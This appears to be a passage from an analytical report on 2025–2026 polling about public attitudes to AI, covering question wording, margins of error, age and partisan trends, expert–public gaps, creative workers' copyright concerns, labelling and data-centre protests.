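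Pew Research Center asked Americans for their overall view of AI in two ways in 2026. In February, for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), it asked about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years". In June, for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which Roser uses, it asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel.

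The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked twice about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people by telephone whether AI would do "more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026) and Bentley University also asked about harm and good, but let people answer that the two were equal. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked whether AI was good or bad for society and offered no middle answer (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

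| Poll and dates | Adults | Positive | Negative | In between | Negative answers for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | 16% | 40% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | 17% | 42% | 32% | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 34% | 55% | Not offered | 1.6 |
| Gallup and Bentley, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% | 39% | 52% | 4.3 |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 9% | 52% | 37% | 5.8 |
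| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 18% | 39% | 35% | 2.2 |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 42% | 57% | Not offered | 1.4 |

Quinnipiac repeated its question in September and got almost the same result, with 53 percent expecting more harm than good and 34 percent expecting more good than harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### How wording changes the result

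Positive answers range from 9 to 42 percent, while negative answers vary less, from 39 to 57 percent. Many people who are neither enthusiastic nor hostile will choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one. Someone could truthfully cite Pew's June poll to say that hardly anyone is excited about AI, or Ipsos to say that more than four in ten Americans think it is good for society.

The lack of a middle option in one of those two polls can't explain the whole gap between them. If it did, the 37 percent who chose the middle option in Pew's poll would have to split about 33 to 5 in favour of AI when forced to choose. That seems very unlikely for people who described themselves as equally concerned and excited.

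The two questions also measure different things. Pew's June question was about feelings, while Ipsos asked for a judgement. A patient about to have an operation may be more concerned than excited and still think surgery is a good thing. In February, Pew did ask for a judgement about society, so that question is closer to the Ipsos one. The February results would match those of Ipsos if the people who gave a mixed answer or weren't sure split about 26 to 17 in AI's favour, which is believable.

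Some results barely change with the wording of the question. In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace about right, 2 percent thought it too slow and 16 percent weren't sure. In October, a poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent answered "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Almost nobody was undecided in the October poll, yet about the same share thought AI was moving too fast.

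An ambiguous question can produce a strange result even with a good sample. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and only 5 percent expected a positive one. But 30 percent of Americans told Ipsos there was a big chance that AI's growth would lead to American dominance of the technology. Someone could reasonably give both answers if they expected the competition to become more dangerous and the United States to win it.

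### The rise in concern since 2021

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement six times.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

In 2021 Pew worded the question differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explaining that such programs learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. That makes AI sound more modest than the bare term does, so the change of wording could have raised concern by itself. The 2022 result suggests that it didn't, because Pew had dropped the phrase "computer programs" by then and the share who were more concerned rose by only one point.

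Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey. By the summer survey, millions of people had tried it, Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, and prominent researchers had warned that AI might cause human extinction. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these events, so they are not evidence that the artists' campaigns in particular caused the increase.

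The rise from 50 to 52 percent in the latest year could easily be chance. A poll's margin of error shows how far its result is likely to be from the answer the pollster would get by asking everyone, in 95 samples out of 100. Pew published a margin of 1.8 points for June 2026, and Mahoning Matters gives 1.6 points for June 2025. Either result could be off, so the margin for the change between them is larger than both:

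margin of the change = √(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points.

A two-point rise falls inside that margin. Pew draws on one panel, so some people probably answered in both years, which would make the comparison slightly more precise. But the percentages are rounded, so the exact rise could be anywhere from one point to three.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point rise since 2021. The 2021 survey would have needed a margin of error of about 15 points, which is what a random sample of roughly 40 people would give, and Pew's panel surveys include thousands.

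Other pollsters did record a rise in the latest year. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, and the share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less of it from people who had expected more good. In the Gallup and Bentley poll, the share who saw more harm rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, but Gallup had recorded 40 percent in 2023. Americans seem about as worried as they were three years earlier, after a dip that appears only in Gallup's figures.

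Ipsos (2026) notes that its poll is subject to errors other than sampling error. The margin of sampling error is 2 points for questions it asked everyone and 2.8 points for those it asked half the sample. Neither margin covers errors caused by loaded or confusing questions, or by people declining to take part.

### Which benefits people expect

Annenberg asked about AI's impact on 13 areas of life, six in the summer and seven in late winter. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. The table shows some of the results.

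| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| The environment | 15% | 48% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 12% | 51% |
| Jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

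The public believes some of the industry's best-known promises much more than others. Most people find it plausible that AI will help medical researchers, as Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman have predicted. Few believe it will help the environment, and not many expect the general prosperity that Elon Musk has described. These views roughly match the evidence so far, which shows some of the clearest gains in medical imaging.

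Hope that AI will benefit medicine is not new, and more than one pollster has found it. The headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited benefits to medical advances and harm to education. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found optimism about scientific advances but more pessimism overall.

People can be hopeful about medicine and pessimistic about AI without contradicting themselves. When Pew asked in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, 7 percent images and videos, and only 1 percent anything medical. People who think of chatbots when asked about "AI" may give little weight to cancer research, even if they would be enthusiastic about it when asked.

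Ipsos asked about four possible benefits of AI, and no more than about a third of Americans saw a "big chance" of any of them. Making everyday tasks easier came first with 34 percent, followed by American dominance in AI with 30 percent. Twenty percent saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, while 38 percent saw little or no chance. Only 13 percent saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs, and 52 percent saw little or no chance, ABC News reported.

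These numbers understate how many people expect some benefit, because someone who expects a moderate benefit wouldn't choose "big chance". About four in ten people fell between the two extremes on productivity. Still, Americans were more willing to predict harm in strong terms. Ipsos found that 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, about as many as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

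The doubts about productivity are surprising, because 61 percent of chatbot users in Pew's February survey said the software helped their productivity and 9 percent said it hurt. But only 21 percent of users, or about one in ten of all adults, said it helped a lot. Many people seem to have found chatbots mildly useful, which is far less than the transformation that AI companies predict.

### What people think AI companies want

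In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what they thought AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey on a volunteer panel, so the published margin of error of 2.7 points is less dependable than Pew's. Respondents answered yes or no to each of four aims.

| Aim | All | Under 30 | 65 and over | Democrats | Republicans |
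|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 71% | 79% | 83% | 75% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 72% | 80% | 83% | 71% |
| Advance science and medicine | 71% | 65% | 79% | 70% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 68% | 68% | 65% | 76% |

Many respondents must have believed that the companies had both good and selfish motives. Since 71 percent and 78 percent add up to 149 percent, at least 49 percent answered yes to both scientific progress and more power. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes power and replacing workers as the "top motives", but respondents weren't asked to rank them. Someone who thinks a company mainly wants to cure diseases, but would also enjoy the resulting influence, would have answered yes to both.

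The question is also about intentions rather than results, so the 71 percent figure doesn't mean that seven in ten Americans expect AI to deliver medical advances. A company could sincerely try to advance medicine and fail, or care only about profit and still produce a useful drug.

Other polls suggest that distrust of the companies is part of why people doubt the benefits. In March, 5 percent told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47 percent said they did not, up from 37 percent a year earlier. In September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27 percent in the Gallup and Bentley survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. All these results are consistent with people thinking that the technology works well but that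 its owners will keep the proceeds.

### Good for me, bad for society

Americans are consistently less gloomy about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on everyone.

| Poll | Effect on the person answering | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 23% positive, 31% negative | 16% positive, 40% negative |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 50% good, 49% bad | 42% good, 57% bad |
| Fox News, November 2025 (voters) | 50% good | 37% good |

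The Fox News figures come from *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025), where the personal question was about day-to-day life. Quinnipiac also asks about day-to-day life, but a clear majority of its respondents expect harm. This may be because Quinnipiac asks people to weigh future harm against future good, which can lead them to imagine what could go wrong.

The gap may exist because people judge AI's effect on their own lives from experience and its effect on society from the news. Someone might, for example, have a pleasant conversation with a chatbot and then read about layoffs. If so, people's answers about their own lives are probably better evidence of what AI has done so far, and their answers about society reflect what they have heard.

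But both answers can also be right. A small publisher might save money with generated covers and still believe that, for the country, the loss to illustrators outweighs the savings. Polling on jobs shows this more clearly. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of adults said AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. If, hypothetically, AI eliminated one job in ten, the pessimists would be right about the country, and nine workers in ten would be right to think their own jobs were safe.

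Workers are becoming less confident about this. The share concerned for their own jobs was 21 percent in April 2025, nine points lower.

### More use has not brought more confidence

Technology companies often assume that people will come to like AI once they use it, and use has grown. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024. The real increase may be larger, because the earlier question counted anyone who had ever tried one, while the newer one asked whether people "ever use" them. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026.

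Over the same two years, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's polls, both AI use and expectations of harm rose. Wider experience of chatbots may have reassured some people, but not enough to change the national figures.

People who use AI heavily think better of it than people who don't use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29 percent a negative one. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a positive impact and 54 percent a negative one. This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. People who already dislike AI will avoid it, and 60 percent of the non-users in Pew's survey gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots.

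Using chatbots isn't always a sign of approval either. Among employed adults, 38 percent told Pew they used chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer may expect it. A quarter of all chatbot users said they didn't enjoy using them much or at all.

Growth in AI use may not be steady. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 percent in late winter to 21 percent in summer. It is too early to call this a decline, because school holidays may explain some of the rise and many people use AI in search engines without noticing.

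### Young adults

Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, and their views of AI have worsened fastest. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
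| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The national figure for concern has stayed near 50 percent since 2023 partly because two age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. If about 400 people under 30 answered each survey (Pew's exact numbers may differ), the margin of error for a change between two years would be at least seven points, so the group's latest one-year rise of eight points would barely exceed it. The group's 24-point rise since 2021 is far too large to be chance.

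Whether the young are the most negative group depends on the question. People over 65 are still slightly more likely to be concerned than excited, but the young are clearly the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 48 percent of those under 30 expected a negative effect over 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. In Ipsos's survey, 65 percent of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. Older people may find AI unsettling without expecting it to do much damage, and the young may be more pessimistic because a 20-year forecast covers most of their careers.

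Young adults aren't more cynical about everything, however. In the CBS poll, they were less likely than their elders to say that AI companies wanted more power or to replace workers. But they were also the least likely to believe that the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

### Democrats and Republicans

In the United States, concern about AI is now more common among Democrats than Republicans, the reverse of 2023. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. By June 2026, the figures were 56 percent for Democrats and 49 percent for Republicans, according to Roser.

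The change of president probably explains some of this. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", the share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats. Many respondents were presumably judging the administration rather than the technology.

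The gap between the parties varies by subject. In the October polls, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society, and about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. The parties did not differ on medical research, where 57 percent of each told Annenberg they expected a positive impact. Ipsos found that 26 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19 percent the Republicans, and 49 percent neither.

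### How firmly people hold these views

People with strong opinions about AI are mostly against it. In the Ipsos poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. In Pew's February survey, 20 percent expected a very negative effect and 4 percent a very positive one. But giving a strong answer requires no sacrifice, so these results can't show whether people would pay more for a book made without AI, change their vote or give up a useful chatbot.

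Annenberg's surveys are a better guide to how stable opinions are, because 1,241 people answered both. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Most people apparently have a real leaning, but many will pick a different answer a few months later.

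The same surveys show that a specific objection can grow without any change in the general outlook. Between late winter and summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change well within the margin of error. A data centre has a site and a planning application, so neighbours have something definite to oppose, and they may worry about electricity bills whatever they think of AI.

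Quinnipiac came closer to measuring strength of belief by mentioning a downside. In September, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most people would barely notice a slowdown, and many already wanted one.

### AI experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It drew the experts mainly from authors and speakers at AI conferences, and published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

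| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

The gap is far larger than those between political parties or age groups. The gap may have changed, because the survey came before the advances of 2025 and 2026 and before many AI executives began calling for a slower pace. By June 2026, 71 percent of the public expected fewer jobs.

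AI experts understand better than most people what the software can do, and some of the public's doubts may come from using older or weaker chatbots. But the experts in Pew's study also chose careers in AI, and many would gain from its success. Their technical knowledge doesn't make them authorities on wages, schools or who will receive the profits. Among these experts, 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. More than half of the experts, like more than half of the public, worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

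Surveys of experts and the public can't show whether AI will benefit society, but both groups may turn out to be partly right about work. AI made customer-support staff faster in some studies, which fits the experts' optimism. The public's pessimism fits the Danish finding that chatbots saved workers time without raising their pay.

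## Does the public share the creative workers' objections?

When pollsters ask directly about the creative workers' complaints, most people agree with at least some of them, especially those about payment and labels. But pollsters seldom ask, and people explaining their own worries about AI usually talk about jobs, privacy, lost skills or electricity bills. Public doubt and the campaigns against generative AI grew over the same years, but only some of the concerns are the same.

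### Creativity and labels

Americans are pessimistic about AI's effect on creativity. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of a random sample of 5,023 adults in June 2025, in which 53 percent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 percent expected it to make them better. But this worry is about everyone's abilities, and someone can hold it without caring whether illustrators get paid.

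People are more positive about AI's effect on their own creativity, as they are about its effect on their own lives in general. In February 2026, 43 percent of American chatbot users told Pew Research Center that chatbots helped their creativity, and 22 percent said chatbots hurt it.

Labels have much broader support. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,014 members of its volunteer panel in February 2026. It found that 79 percent wanted publications to disclose AI-made visuals, and about 80 percent wanted them to disclose AI-written articles even when a journalist had overseen the writing. Support fell to 60 percent where AI had only suggested ideas, and to 49 percent where it had only proofread. But someone may want a label just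 to know what they are looking at, without objecting to AI art.

Americans seem to mind AI less in the arts than in politics or news. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* asked people to imagine liking something and then learning that AI had played a part in it. If AI had helped write a candidate's speech, 71 percent said they would like the candidate less, and 56 percent would think less of a news article written by AI. Fewer would think less of a painting (49 percent) or a song (38 percent), and 58 percent said their opinion of the song would not change.

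Young adults' views are closer to the artists' than older adults' views are. Among those under 30, 66 percent would like the painting less, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. Angus Reid Forum USA found a similar pattern in its volunteer panel of 1,007 adults, where 55 percent overall and 71 percent of Generation Z preferred musicians not to use AI in their creative work. These respondents were predicting their reactions to imaginary cases, but in experiments an AI label lowered people's ratings of a work by only about 5 percent.

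### Whom people trust to make things

In July 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans whom they would trust to do various jobs: humans, AI or humans using AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer. For making films, 56 percent trusted humans, 34 percent humans using AI, and 14 percent AI. Trust in humans using AI had risen by six points in a year, and trust in humans by three.

The public was least protective of advertising, from which many illustrators, photographers and designers earn much of their income. Only 44 percent trusted humans to create ads, and the share who trusted AI to do so rose from 24 to 31 percent in a year.

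YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) shows how much public acceptance of AI depends on the task. In April, YouGov asked a volunteer panel of 1,082 Americans which uses of AI were acceptable in a film. Each person saw 10 of 15 uses, so the margin of error for each result is somewhat wider than the published 3.9 points.

| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the actors | 14% | 71% |
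| Playing one role that a human normally would | 22% | 62% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 20% | 55% |
| Writing the script | 33% | 50% |
| Composing the score | 36% | 47% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 55% | 28% |
| Generating visual effects | 63% | 22% |
| Translating subtitles | 65% | 22% |

The public strongly supports the actors' union's position on synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood. It is less concerned about AI dubbing, for which the union won a consent rule in 2026. It is most lenient about AI subtitles, although translators may have lost more work to AI than illustrators have. People seem to sympathise most with workers they can see or name, not necessarily with those who have lost the most work.

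### Consent and payment

Poll results on AI training vary widely with the question, and often with who paid for the poll. In a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults, 67 percent wanted to make companies pay for the content they had used from creators, and 9 percent did not. Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned the survey, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, and announced that the public "overwhelmingly" supported payment.

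The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, published a poll with the opposite headline, *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026). The firm Freshwater Strategy asked voters whether Britain should let AI models learn from publicly available online content such as websites, news articles and images, and supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 points.

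The two results don't contradict each other, because a person can think that AI companies should be allowed to learn from a photograph but should have to pay for it. Neither question covered whether the owner should be able to refuse. The publisher's question mentioned creators but not any cost to users, while the trade group's question used the word "learn" for what models do and listed photographs with blogs and forums.

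The trade group's figures also reveal a sharp division. Supporters were ahead by 37 points among AI users, who made up 68 percent of voters. If x is the lead among everyone else, then

0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × x = 14, so x ≈ −35.

People who don't use AI therefore opposed the idea by about 35 points. CCIA argues that the political case for its position will strengthen as more people use AI. It assumes new users will adopt existing users' opinions, but in the United States the public has not become more confident as use has grown.

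YouGov's own questions have produced less decisive results. In *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024), YouGov asked 12,841 Americans on its panel about training AI on the open internet, including copyrighted data. The most popular answer drew 44 percent. In another American poll, 28 percent thought AI companies rarely or never asked permission to use people's material, while 22 percent thought they always or usually did. The other half chose neither view, so many Americans may be unaware of the practice that campaigners call theft.

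In an earlier Pew survey cited by the Benton Institute, 54 percent of Americans said that programs such as ChatGPT and DALL-E should credit the sources they rely on, while 14 percent said they didn't need to.

The most detailed evidence on what people would accept comes from Australia. *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (Talbot Mills Research, 2026) combined national surveys with focus groups for SafeAI.org.au, whose name suggests an interest in finding concern. In May 2026, six focus groups discussed a scheme modelled on radio, in which AI companies would pay a capped fee and artists would share it. All six groups thought it was a fair compromise, and several participants compared it to Spotify. Participants wanted the companies to pay but were not attached to the existing copyright system.

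These groups' position is closer to collective licensing than to prior consent. They would support a songwriter who wants a fee, but might not support a First Nations community that wants to keep its songs out of every model.

Just 3 percent of the people who chose to respond to the British government's copyright consultation agreed with the government. A TechRadar headline described them as 3 percent of "the public", but the consultation was not a poll.

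### How many people make AI images

In February 2026, 24 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. On YouGov's panel two months later, 31 percent had used AI of any kind to create or edit images. Among teenagers, 38 percent used chatbots to make or edit images or videos, according to Pew's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2023, since updated).

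Refusal is much less common among the public than among committed objectors. In the YouGov poll, 37 percent had not made AI images and would not consider it, while another 26 percent had not made any but would consider it. Jiang and colleagues found that 88 percent of the professional artists they surveyed never used image generators in their work. The public is warier of using AI to write poetry or lyrics, which 56 percent would not consider.

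People can make AI images without siding with the companies. A parent who generates a dragon for a birthday invitation would probably never have hired an illustrator, but may still want film studios to hire one. Several of the queer artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed also distinguished between private and commercial use. Still, the numbers suggest that a general boycott of AI images would require many sympathisers to give up something they enjoy, while a demand for payment would not.

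### Where creative work ranks among the public's worries

Most American polls don't list creative work among the risks of AI, so they can't show how it ranks. ABC News's report on an October 2026 poll included hacking, job losses, the loss of independent judgement and economic inequality, but no risks concerning art or copyright. In that poll, 54 percent saw economic inequality as a high risk. In an April Fox News poll, voters were most negative about AI's effect on privacy, which 63 percent thought it hurt, and job creation, at 56 percent.

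People sometimes raise related worries without prompting. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to explain why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This concern is similar to that of artists who refuse AI because they value making things by hand, but it has little to do with the property claims of novelists suing over pirated books.

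Australia provides a rare ranking. In January 2026 Talbot Mills asked 2,010 adults about 17 possible concerns.

| Concern | Very or moderately concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Criminal misuse and cybercrime | 84% |
| Less human creativity and critical thinking | 80% |
| Loss of jobs | 77% |
| AI content replacing musicians' and artists' work | 74% |
| Copyright problems caused by training | 72% |
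| Environmental effects | 69% |
| Greater inequality | 66% |

Of the 17 concerns, the replacement of artists ranked eleventh and copyright tied for twelfth. The ranking means less than it seems to, because only 18 points separated the first concern from the last and respondents could express concern about all 17. When Talbot Mills let people name their own concerns, people mentioned jobs, misinformation and privacy.

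Jobs are therefore the main concern that the public shares with creative workers. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, and most respondents in the CBS News poll thought AI companies wanted to replace human workers. The Hollywood unions can appeal to that fear directly. Copyright campaigners have to persuade people whose own work may never have been used for training, such as accountants or drivers, that how developers obtain training data matters to them too.

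### Optimism and opposition in other countries

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found less concern about AI in many of the 24 other countries it covered than in the United States. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. High concern is not limited to English-speaking countries or the richest ones.

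Other surveys find a clearer division between richer and poorer countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, 83 percent of respondents in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average, which probably exaggerates the gap.

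The artists' movement follows this pattern only loosely. Its best-known open letters are in English, but Dutch authors, Hungarian musicians and a German collecting society have all taken action, and Japanese freelancers have reported widespread fear for their livelihoods. Most of these places are fairly rich and have collecting societies or professional bodies able to organise a campaign. Where such bodies are weak, artists may object just as much but leave fewer public records of it. China is one of the countries most optimistic about AI, yet the Chinese digital painters whom Meng and colleagues interviewed worried about copyright for five years.

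### Did the campaigns change opinion?

The timing suggests that the artists' campaigns had little effect on general concern about AI. Most of the rise that Pew Research Center (2026) recorded came by summer 2023, when the Hollywood strikes were only one of several possible causes. The largest campaigns over AI training came later, including the Statement on AI Training in October 2024 and "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026, and concern rose little. Lange and Rozen (2026) report in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* that the share of Americans worried about the increased use of AI rose only from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in June 2026 in Reuters/Ipsos polling.

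General concern is a crude test, however, because the campaigners were trying to change opinion about training. Two British polls address this more directly. On 18 October 2024, four days before the Statement on AI Training appeared, YouGov asked 5,406 adults under what circumstances AI companies should be allowed to scrape content from publishers and artists (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content*, 2024). It repeated the question with 9,816 adults in March 2026, eleven days before the government announced its retreat.

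British campaigners were highly visible between the two YouGov polls. In February 2025, on the day the silent album came out, all the major national newspapers printed the same protest on their front covers (Fortune, 2025). Yet the most popular of YouGov's five answers drew 44 percent in both polls, and no answer's share changed by more than four points. The campaign may have kept opinion from moving towards the technology companies, but it evidently didn't win over a large part of the public.

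The campaign may not have needed to change public opinion, because it was aimed at ministers, who probably paid more attention to newspaper owners, famous musicians and thousands of consultation responses than to a national poll. Public opinion may also influence the campaign, since a public already suspicious of AI companies gives newspapers and celebrities a reason to join.

An experiment could separate the campaigns' effect from that of the events around them. A pollster with a randomly recruited panel would assign people by lot to read one of four things:

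1. The Statement on AI Training, with the names of its most famous signatories.
2. The same statement without the names.
3. A news report about AI and layoffs that doesn't mention artists.
4. An article on an unrelated subject.

Everyone would then answer the same questions about consent, payment and AI in general, and again three months later. If the layoffs report raised general concern as much as the statement did, that would suggest the public was reacting to events rather than to artists. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the celebrities added. To see whether opinions affect behaviour, the pollster could also give each person $10 and let them spend some of it on a print by a human artist.

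Suppose half the public supports prior consent and the pollster wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people,

or roughly 6,300 altogether. If a quarter dropped out before the second round, the pollster would have to start with about 8,400. That is expensive but feasible, since Pew has questioned more than 5,000 people in a single survey.

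The experiment would still exaggerate the effect of a real campaign, because most people read open letters only if someone asks them to. Campaigners could measure the real effect by buying newspaper advertisements in randomly chosen towns and polling both those towns and the others.

### Data centres and graduation ceremonies

The largest protests against AI in 2026 were about data centres rather than art. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections that November. They list temporary halts to construction in San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and all of Thailand. Most people in Thailand had told Ipsos that AI did more good than harm. ABC News reported in October that about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and that even more opposed them in their own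 communities.

These protesters have different reasons from the artists. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. A model trained on licensed pictures uses as much electricity as one trained on scraped pictures, so even a complete victory for the copyright campaign would not lower the neighbours' bills. Moving a data centre to another state would satisfy the neighbours without helping illustrators.

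The two groups can still help each other. Artists who reject generative AI benefit when it becomes slower or more expensive to build, while those who want licensing fees need AI companies to stay in business. In Australia, the leaked proposals linked copyright to the government's hopes of attracting AI investment, which gives musicians a reason to care what the public thinks of data centres. In May 2026, Talbot Mills found that 40 percent of Australians viewed data centres favourably and 33 percent unfavourably, with the rest unsure. Australian musicians therefore can't rely on the local anger that American campaigners have used.

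Students may be more natural allies. Luccioni and LaCroix report that students have been booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. One obvious reason is that graduates are entering the job market. According to Gallup, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent. Young adults are also the age group most likely to think less of a painting on learning that AI made it. But they use chatbots more than older adults do, and some of the students who boo AI may also use it for their coursework.

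A few protesters have damaged property. Some threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, writing "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Luccioni and LaCroix think that broad protest against "AI" can feed the hype around it. Creative workers who join such a broad movement take a more practical risk. Those asking for a licence or a contract clause need companies and governments to negotiate with them, which becomes harder if the public associates their cause with property damage.
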